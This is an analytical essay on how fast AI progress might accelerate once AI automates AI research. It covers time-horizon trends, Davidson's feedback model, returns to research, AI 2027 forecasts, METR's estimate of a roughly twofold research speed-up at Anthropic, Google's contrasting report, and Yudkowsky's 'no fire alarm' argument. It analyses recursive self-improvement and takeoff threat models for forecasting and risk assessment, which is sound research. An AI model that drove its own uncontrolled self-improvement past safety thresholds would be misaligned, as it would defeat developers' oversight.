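METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long a tenfold fall in error rate takes. If the same simple model of independent errors holds, an AI's horizon doubles each time its error rate halves. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings, so an AI would go from nearly always failing at a task to usually succeeding in about 14 months, which is fast enough to surprise an industry but far too slow for an abrupt takeoff.

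AI progress could become much steeper if models learned to correct their own mistakes, because that skill could improve performance on many tasks at once. If an AI that makes mistakes in 10% of its steps suddenly learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate would fall to 1%, and its success rate on every 30-step task would rise from 4% to 74%. Reasoning models do some of this, and their arrival in 2024 is the best test so far of how such a skill affects progress. They put the broad indexes months ahead of their earlier trend, and the indexes rose faster afterwards.

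This reply therefore leaves most of the update from smooth progress in place for general ability. It leaves much less in place for impact, because customers, governments and rivals may all respond to the same few levels of reliability. An AI reliable enough to do research unaided might also speed up the trend itself, a possibility that the models of automated research take into account.

### Reinforcement learning since 2023

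Pope defended an approach in which models learn mostly by imitating text, with a small amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning, and AI does a growing share of AI research. If his argument applied only to the older approach, it would have little relevance to the systems of 2026.

Pope's forecast of smooth progress held up fairly well through the change. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so we can't credit the acceleration of 2024 to any one of them. Even together, they did not cause a multi-year leap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, within about two months of the straight-line trend since late 2024. It led on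 mathematics tests but not on software engineering, so AI was still better at some things than at others, as Pope had predicted.

Byrnes, who disagrees with Pope about takeoff, supplies some of the best evidence that models still get most of their ability from imitation. His *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* argues that reinforcement learning contributes a lot, but imitation contributes far more. In one experiment he cites, problems that a model could solve after reinforcement learning were usually ones it could also solve without that training, given up to about 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 90%, that is a 900-fold increase, or about ten bits of information. Imitation supplies the hundreds of bits needed to get from random text to a 0.1% chance.

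Byrnes warns that this experiment used older, open models. Another study reports that reinforcement learning produced solutions that the original model never found, however many attempts it made. Byrnes doubts that the study proved this, because small improvements at each step multiply. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model from practically never completing a task to completing it regularly, without teaching it any step it could not already take.

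Pope's list of failed methods has held up worst. It included language models that set themselves programming exercises and learn from the practice. Companies now routinely have models attempt large numbers of problems, check the answers automatically and train on the successes. Even in 2023, eleven disappointing methods were limited evidence. Someone who initially thought every frequency of leaps equally likely should, after eleven failures, estimate a 48% chance that at least one of the next eleven methods will cause a leap. Pope had good reasons to start with a lower estimate, but they came from his view of how learning works, not from the list.

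The related claim that most new methods add little has better support. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

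Most of the rest comes from a few innovations whose benefit grows with computing power, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. This is evidence against the basement version of abrupt takeoff, because a small team without much hardware would gain little from them. But small experiments can also lead researchers to badly underestimate a new method, so a large company that tried one at full scale might get a bigger gain than anyone expected. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding could support either side of the argument about an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

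The list-sorting reply's point about practice data also needs revising. Pope treated Go as an exception in 2023, but proof checkers and automatic tests now let companies generate scored practice in mathematics and much of programming. The mathematics results in 2026 came suddenly, which fits Pope's explanation of why Go was sudden, but the exception now includes some of the skills that AI research requires. Experimental science and running a business still have no automatic score.

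His claim that learning while running is a matter of degree is the hardest to judge. The continuous learners he mentioned show that the methods known in 2023 gave no great advantage, but an unknown method might. In 2026, Byrnes still believed that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, which would make the difference one of kind.

### If the decisive AI is not a language model

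Pope's argument and the record since 2019 both concern deep learning as companies now practise it, but Byrnes expects takeoff to come from something else. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that researchers are making up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that seem to run one general learning method. The genome that specifies it is small, yet people used the same cortex design to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how the cortex works, and nobody has turned any of them into an AI that can do what people do. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that researchers do not yet understand.

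Byrnes therefore guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take about a thousandth of the computing power used for the largest language models of 2022, and might need only a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. AI 2027 puts the comparable figure for language models in the millions. Byrnes expects this transition to take two years at most. At the short end, a single training run might go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within a week, without any recursive self-improvement. Only the short end of his range is abrupt takeoff in the sense of hours to weeks, though even the long end would start with an AI that had hardly affected the world.

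Byrnes expects so little warning because the new AI would not learn by imitation. A language model becomes useful early by copying what people have written, but is then hard to improve much further. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. It would be worse than existing language models, and so attract little interest, until it was nearly as capable as a person. By then, he thinks, whatever had brought it that far would take it further with little extra work.

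If Byrnes is right, smooth progress in language models is about as probable whether or not an abrupt takeoff is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Scaling laws for transformers don't apply to other kinds of systems. Byrnes notes that even among existing designs, transformers and an older type of network improve along different curves as they grow. Pope's argument could be completely correct about deep learning and still have almost no bearing on this scenario.

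Pope partly answers this, because he thinks the brain and current AI already learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next, with a little reinforcement learning to direct behavior. Evolution and AI researchers arrived at this combination separately, which suggests that few other methods work well. Byrnes objects that children who grow up without a full language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start to produce any. The example shows that people can do something text imitation can't, but not how different the underlying method has to be.

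A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argues that Christiano's point that weaker versions come first applies to any new method. Developers would get some early use out of the weak version by combining it with language models and imitation. They would also run the method on huge clusters long before anyone could make it work on a single graphics card. The commenter expects such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence can run on a gaming computer.

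The same reply disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Getting from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power, by the commenter's estimate. Whether that slows progress depends on how much computing power the new AI needs when it first works. If it needs the largest cluster in existence, scaling it up requires building more chips. But Byrnes expects it to first work at a thousandth of the scale of 2022, in which case any large company could give it 300 times as much computing power in an afternoon.

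Efficiency raises a similar problem. The commenter thinks the first version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to learn what a person learns in a lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings, so closing the gap at that pace would take five to seven years. Byrnes replies that the pace reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, and would not carry over to brain-like AI. He challenges his critics to name the bottleneck that would hold back a brain-like AI once it was impressive but not yet superhuman. They have named several plausible ones, but nobody can measure them until such an AI exists.

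In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can go unsolved for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. He acknowledged that billions of dollars of investment might have produced a proof sooner. A year and a half later, a mathematician and a language model found a proof. It arrived suddenly, but it came from a large company using the best-funded kind of AI rather than from a small team with a neglected idea.

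New approaches are also less neglected than they were. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that leading figures such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever doubt that enlarging language models will be enough, although there is little evidence that scaling is about to stop working. If investors put billions into the alternatives, Christiano's rule that crowded fields progress gradually starts to apply to them too.

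Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* expects a new approach to continue the existing trend in AI progress. Companies have little reason to risk switching while language models keep improving. If language models stall, companies will spend a few months trying alternatives, and progress will then resume from where it stopped at about the same rate. Earlier changes of method went roughly this way. But the essay also says that companies could give a new approach enough computing power for a brain-sized model almost immediately, because they have already built the data centers. That removes one constraint that made the rise of the transformer gradual.

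Pope's update should be smaller the more likely it is that a different kind of AI will be the first to far surpass people. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance that language models or their close descendants will be first, and 40% to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. She thinks abrupt takeoff is 20% likely in the first case and 40% likely in the second, so her overall credence in it is 28%. If Pope convinces her that deep learning hardly ever produces a sharp jump, and she cuts the 20% to 2%, her overall credence falls only to about 17%. About 16 of those 17 percentage points come from the new kind of AI.

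If the success of language models persuades her to raise the chance that they will get there first from 60% to 85%, her credence in abrupt takeoff would fall further, to about 8%. In this example, the abilities of language models matter more than how smoothly they gained them. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn the limits he expects of them into concrete predictions, but in *Foom and Doom 1* he predicts that language models will never, without human help, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue.

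## Models that predict gradual progress first and rapid acceleration later

Byrnes expects gradual progress to end when a new kind of AI arrives. Defenders of fast continuous takeoff think progress can accelerate rapidly without a new kind of AI or a sudden jump. In their view, the kind of AI that companies already build will do a growing share of AI research, speeding it up slightly at first and enormously later. They expect the speedup to stay slight for years, so years of gradual progress barely test this view.

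In models of fast continuous takeoff, the years of gradual progress and the later acceleration follow from the same assumptions, so these models do more than add "until the threshold" to an ordinary trend forecast. They also include how much AI speeds up AI research, which people can measure before takeoff.

### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson's 2023 model places every AI, present or future, on a single scale of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore counts the same as doubling the computing power.

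The model needs an estimate of where human-level AI lies on this scale. Davidson's median estimate was that training it would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, about a trillion times as many as the largest training runs of 2022 used. His best guess was that an AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, would take 10,000 times fewer operations to train, though he thought the gap could be as small as tenfold or as large as a billionfold.

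In Davidson's model, effective compute grows as companies spend more on training and researchers improve chips and algorithms. Davidson took the link between research and improvement from standard economic models of growth, in which more research brings faster progress but new ideas become harder to find. Spending also rises once investors realise how valuable AI could be.

The feedback comes from automation. As effective compute rises from the 20% level towards the human level, AI can do a larger share of all cognitive tasks, including those in chip design and AI research. AI's work adds to that of human researchers, so chips and algorithms improve faster. Effective compute then rises faster, and AI can soon do even more of the research. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow the rest, and one parameter sets how much. In Davidson's simulations, the feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about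 2.5.

Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means with modest effort from users, whether or not anyone has put the AI to work. His takeoff ends at human level, where takeoff in the usual sense begins. He expected the next stage, from human level to far beyond it, to take less than a year, so his forecast counts as a fast continuous takeoff.

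In Davidson's model, the length of takeoff depends on the size of the gap and how fast AI crosses it. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow a hundredfold. AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth, or in two years at hundredfold growth. Crossing that gap in three years, his median takeoff length, would require about twentyfold growth a year.

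He found arguments for both a small gap and a large one. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large needs about ten times as much computing power to train. If chimps could not do 20% of human tasks, the whole gap might be no more than tenfold. But people have probably automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks their ancestors did in 1700, when most of them farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise use its memory and tireless attention to do a fifth of today's tasks long before it could do all of them.

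Davidson gave the following probabilities, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. The right-hand column shows how they would change if his median requirement for human-level AI were 10³¹ operations.

| Length of takeoff | Probability, 10³⁶ operations | Probability, 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

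He warned that these numbers were still changing and that the 10% was especially shaky. Sudden jumps accounted for only part of his probability of a short takeoff, because he thought a takeoff of less than a year was about 15% likely even if progress had no breaks.

If human-level AI needs less computing power than Davidson thought, it will arrive sooner and takeoff will be shorter. The rapid but gradual progress since 2019 is evidence that it does need less. That progress can therefore lower a person's credence in a takeoff of weeks while raising their credence in one of under a year.

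It isn't clear whether takeoff in Davidson's sense has begun. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output, or $500 billion for each percentage point. At that rate, the roughly $200 billion that generative AI was earning by August 2026 corresponds to less than half a percent of cognitive tasks. AI can certainly do more than that, since revenue lags behind ability and customers usually gain more than they pay, but nobody has measured how much more.

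### Why the early years look ordinary

Suppose a research project needs many kinds of task in fixed proportions, and AI learns to do a share f of the work instantly. The human researchers move to the remaining tasks, which make up 1 − f of the work. The project then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so research speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

Research runs 1.25 times as fast if AI does 20% of the work, 50 times as fast if it does 98%, and 100 times as fast if it does 99%. The first 20 percentage points of automation therefore increase the speed of research by only a quarter, whereas the single point from 98% to 99% doubles it. Davidson's own estimates for the early part of the curve are similar, at about 1.3 times for 20% and 1.8 times for 40%.

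It takes a great many observations to detect a small speed-up. Suppose one model has no feedback and predicts that AI will progress at exactly its old rate. Another includes feedback and predicts 1.05 times the old rate, because AI does about 5% of the research. Measurements of the rate typically miss by 0.2. The expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of the correct model is then

difference² ÷ (2 × error²) = 0.05² ÷ (2 × 0.2²) = 0.031

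One observation therefore favors the correct model by a factor of only about 1.03 (e to the power 0.031). Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 74 independent observations. The next table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research | Expected factor from one observation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.2 |
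| 33% | 1.5 | 23 |
| 50% | 2 | over 100,000 |

The figures in the bottom rows are exaggerated because they treat all error as random. When progress doubles, the main doubts are about what the benchmarks measure and what caused the change, and more observations of the same kind don't remove them. But the upper rows show why data from 2019 to 2024 provide so little evidence about feedback. AI did very little AI research in those years, so models with and without feedback made nearly the same predictions.

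The causes of progress may also change at takeoff. So far, the supply of chips and investment has limited AI progress, and both grow fairly steadily. Once AI can do research without people, its speed of thought and the number of copies that companies can run will matter much more. These advantages contribute almost nothing before then, so smooth earlier progress is weak evidence of how large they will be.

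### Does each improvement pay for the next?

When AI does all the research, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − f) stops being useful because no human tasks are left to limit the pace. Progress from then on depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company can get from a given amount of computing power.

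Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder and takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly one, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above one, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below one, they get longer and the acceleration dies out, much as a reaction does in a nuclear pile below its critical size.

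The length of the first doubling matters too. Davidson's rough estimate starts from about 20,000 good researchers doubling software efficiency every two years, so that each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposed that a doubling would be 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, and so take four million researcher-years. A company able to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of its training hardware. Those copies would do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month. The table uses one month for the first doubling and shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take.

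| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times | 2.5 months |

In 2025 Davidson, by then at Forethought, and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research. Their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, the extremes shown in the table, so progress could either slow down or accelerate. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Epoch AI's estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8, just below the critical value.

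Even at the top of the range, ten doublings take two and a half months, which is longer than an abrupt takeoff. For all ten to finish in a few weeks, the first would also have to take much less than a month. A high r alone therefore supports fast continuous takeoff more than abrupt takeoff.

Past progress provides some evidence about r, but the estimate depends on how one measures research effort, so the same smooth record can imply either an explosion or a fizzle. Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. If effort means the number of researchers and doubles once a year, r is 1.5, which implies an explosion. If effort means the computing power available for experiments and doubles twice a year, r is 0.75, which implies a fizzle.

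The main objection to a software-driven takeoff also rests on this ambiguity. AI systems doing research have to test their ideas on chips, and running more of these systems doesn't create more chips. If experiments take up 30% of a project's time and can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few innovations account for most of the efficiency gains and help mainly at large scale. This strengthens the objection, because small experiments would miss much of those innovations' value.

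Defenders of a software explosion reply that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one, and that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used records from four AI companies to try to estimate how far research labor can replace computing power. One version of their analysis implied that labor can replace it quite easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, implied that it hardly can at all. So the objection is unresolved. If it is right, it is a stronger reason to doubt a takeoff within weeks than one that lasts two years, since companies can build a lot of data centers in two years.

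### A forecast that moved in both directions

AI 2027, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast dates for this kind of takeoff. It predicted that in March 2027 AI would surpass the best human programmers and make research on algorithms five times as fast. For each later step, the project estimated how long people would take without AI, then divided by the speed-up from AI.

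It estimated, for example, that people alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. The speed-up would rise from 5 to 25 times during that step, averaging about 11 times, so the step would take a little over four months. People alone would need another 19 years to get from there to an AI far better than any human researcher, but with a speed-up that rises from 25 to 250 times, it would take about three months.

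In December 2025 the project replaced its model with one in which AI first automates programming and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. After that, progress accelerates on its own if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become hard to find. This condition plays the same role as r above one. The new model predicted full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had, mainly because its designers now expected less speed-up before that point. In spring 2026 the project's leading forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier because AI had progressed faster than they had assumed.

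METR's findings at Anthropic in November then suggested that the December revision had underestimated early speed-up. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was several months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The forecasters' willingness to move their dates in both directions counts in their favor, because it means evidence affects their conclusions. But their dates moved by years while the shape of the forecast, gradual at first and then very fast, stayed the same. That shape is an assumption about feedback, and almost nothing observed before 2026 could have changed it. The smooth growth in METR's time horizons also shouldn't count as a successful prediction, because the forecasters used those horizons to set the model's early course.

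### Twice as fast at Anthropic?

Evidence of how much AI speeds up research can distinguish the hypotheses better than another year of smooth benchmark progress. If feedback builds gradually, AI should make research noticeably faster well before it can do all of it. In threshold models that predict an abrupt takeoff, AI just below the threshold can hardly improve itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

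These estimates imply a rough share of research done by AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times its old rate. AI therefore multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. If AI doing a fraction f of the work multiplies progress by 1 ÷ (1 − f), then f is about 40%. The same calculation gives 18% if total progress was 1.3 times as fast, and 53% if it was three times as fast.

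The share could also be higher than 40%, because some AI progress comes from additional chips, which AI researchers don't supply. If half of the earlier progress came from chips, and that half continued at the same pace, AI must have more than doubled the speed of research to produce the observed total.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that news coverage tended to omit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader ability, and Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming too easy for its models.

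Anthropic's own figures were similar but less firm. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of its report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

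A fixed threshold can make an unimportant difference, such as that between 1.97 and 2, look like a large one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If feedback is gradual, people should expect similar disputes over whether AI has reached a given level, because it passes every level without a visible break.

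### Surveys, code and other weak evidence

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence for a speed-up. Wunan's thread on LessWrong discusses a report in which the heaviest AI users at Anthropic put their productivity gain at a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. One participant did not believe these estimates because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In that 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

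In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. These weaknesses make it hard to draw the distinction that matters, between AI that has no effect on the speed of research and AI that doubles it.

Counting code is more objective, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speed-up at Anthropic from the growth in its code output. Suppose programmers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions. If coding becomes instant, they can do at most twice as much of each. If their code output more than doubles, the proportions can't be fixed. They may be using code to replace other work, or writing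 code that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

A commenter said his team had experienced the second possibility. They could test many more product ideas because code had become easier to produce, but they found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. A large rise in code output therefore shows that AI has changed how people work, but its effect on the speed of progress remains uncertain.

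Benchmarks have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing known results is a prerequisite for original research, but automating it speeds up a company little if researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested more directly whether AI could innovate and found, in early results, that it could not. This fits METR's finding that AI still needed people for the most important work. It is also compatible with a substantial speed-up, since the speed-up, 1 ÷ (1 − f), reaches two when people still do half of the work.

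A total can also accelerate without any feedback. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

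Suppose one quantity starts at 10 and triples every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their sum goes from 11 to 40, then 190, then 1,270, growing 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although each part's growth rate is constant. Benchmark indexes that mix fast-moving fields such as mathematics with slower ones could accelerate in the same way. Evidence of feedback therefore has to include the cause of the acceleration as well as the acceleration itself, which is why METR's access to internal data matters so much.

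### No significant speed-up at Google

Google reached a different conclusion from METR's in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

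A small speed-up would be hard to distinguish from none. If the remaining 12% of code changes represented 12% of all research, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.14, which differs from no speed-up (1.0) by less than a measurement error of 0.2. So Google's finding does not rule out feedback, but it counts against a twofold speed-up across the whole industry and fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers.

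In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI was helping researchers design systems, tune settings, generate training data and find errors, though he did not claim that the process ran without people.

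The two accounts may be compatible. The October report covered the period up to Argon, and three more Gemini 4 models had come out by 18 November. A company can also release several versions of a model in quick succession without improving the model's underlying ability any faster. Help with many parts of the work could also be a "major factor" even if other steps, such as long training runs, kept the overall pace steady.

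Google also had different incentives in the two settings. A large speed-up in a safety report would suggest that the company needs stronger precautions, while the same claim in a newspaper interview makes the company look advanced. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, but neither statement comes from an outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

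Anthropic and Google may really differ, since they organise their research differently and may use AI to different extents. If so, fast continuous takeoff could still begin at one company. But the disagreement makes the case for feedback weaker than it would be on METR's estimate alone, and a factor of two is not established for AI in general.

### What would tell the models apart

If METR is right that AI provides a 1.67-times speed-up, that is evidence against the claim that AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it crosses a threshold. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it, and "mediocre" fairly describes AI at Anthropic in 2026. Defenders of abrupt takeoff can still place the threshold higher, at the point where AI can improve itself without any human help. The speed-up is weaker evidence against that version, but the takeoff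 would have to begin when AI was already doing much of the research.

The result distinguishes less clearly between fast continuous takeoff and slow takeoff, because both allow AI to speed up research before it is superhuman. They differ in how quickly the speed-up grows compared with the wider economy, which can't be determined from a single estimate, however accurate.

Repeated estimates of the research speed-up could help show whether progress is accelerating or running into a bottleneck. If AI's share of research rose from 40% to 60% and then to 80%, the speed-up would rise from 1.67 times to 2.5 and then to 5, provided computing power was not a constraint. If chips or human judgment are the limit, the speed-up should level off even as AI writes more code and passes more tests. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted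 the analysis behind that conclusion.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies also track the share of their research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labor. This share should rise as AI replaces researchers, because companies would spend relatively more on running AI and less on wages. Unlike a benchmark, the measure can't become too easy for the models, but it would also rise if a company simply bought more chips for training.

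Experts disagreed about the likely result at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that some considered a dramatic acceleration possible, while others saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The next year or two should provide strong evidence for or against the second view. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Seven years of gradual progress could not test the models that predict rapid acceleration later, but those models will have failed a test if AI's measured contribution is still below a factor of two by the end of 2027.

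## The prediction that no warning would be recognised

Yudkowsky said little in advance about what AI could do before takeoff, but he predicted how people would react. In October 2017 he wrote that no event would convince everyone that artificial general intelligence was close until it already existed. Enough has happened since 2023 to check most of that prediction.

### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them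 cough. If each student in these groups had been as likely to respond as a student alone, about 98% of the groups would have responded, instead of 38%.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides her worry to avoid looking silly, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that they know something she doesn't. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Yudkowsky considered it a weaker sign of fire than smoke under a door, since he could not remember a single alarm that had turned out to be a real fire.

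Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many impressive results but none that people would recognise as a warning, because they can always explain such results away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without being very intelligent. He also did not expect experts to know when general AI was close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he did so himself.

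One commenter on the essay showed that even perfect forecasters might give no warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the final roll. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year regardless of what had happened so far, a well-informed forecaster would still expect it to be 20 years away just before it arrived. Her estimate would shorten only if some observable progress made AGI more likely to arrive in the next year than in the last.

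Yudkowsky also suggested that in the final years, a flood of papers might report AI mastering one frightening skill after another. Some sceptics might then concede that AGI was 15 or perhaps 10 years away, while heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against worrying about extinction. He called the flood of papers implausibly specific, but gave "a significant chunk" of probability to a simpler story in which people outside a secret project see almost nothing until it succeeds.

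### Freaking out, and the example of Covid

Four months later, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted almost the opposite. He expected the world to be in upheaval by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, with everyone probably "already freaking out". He thought that merely very powerful AI would come years earlier and could raise economic growth to something like 50% a year, which few people could overlook.

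Yudkowsky answered in Yudkowsky and Christiano (September 2021) with the example of Covid. He wrote that one could say the world was freaking out about the virus, but American regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. Politicians were not even discussing the measures that he thought a really alarmed person would take at once. He accused Christiano of imagining a future in which everybody suddenly pays attention to what Christiano cares about.

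Covid supports only part of this argument. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, borders and workplaces within weeks, so alarm can lead to drastic and expensive action. Covid better supports the claim that this action may not be what the people who raised the alarm wanted. Yudkowsky noted that his remark was not about takeoff speed as such.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky chose not to sign because he thought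 the letter asked for too little.

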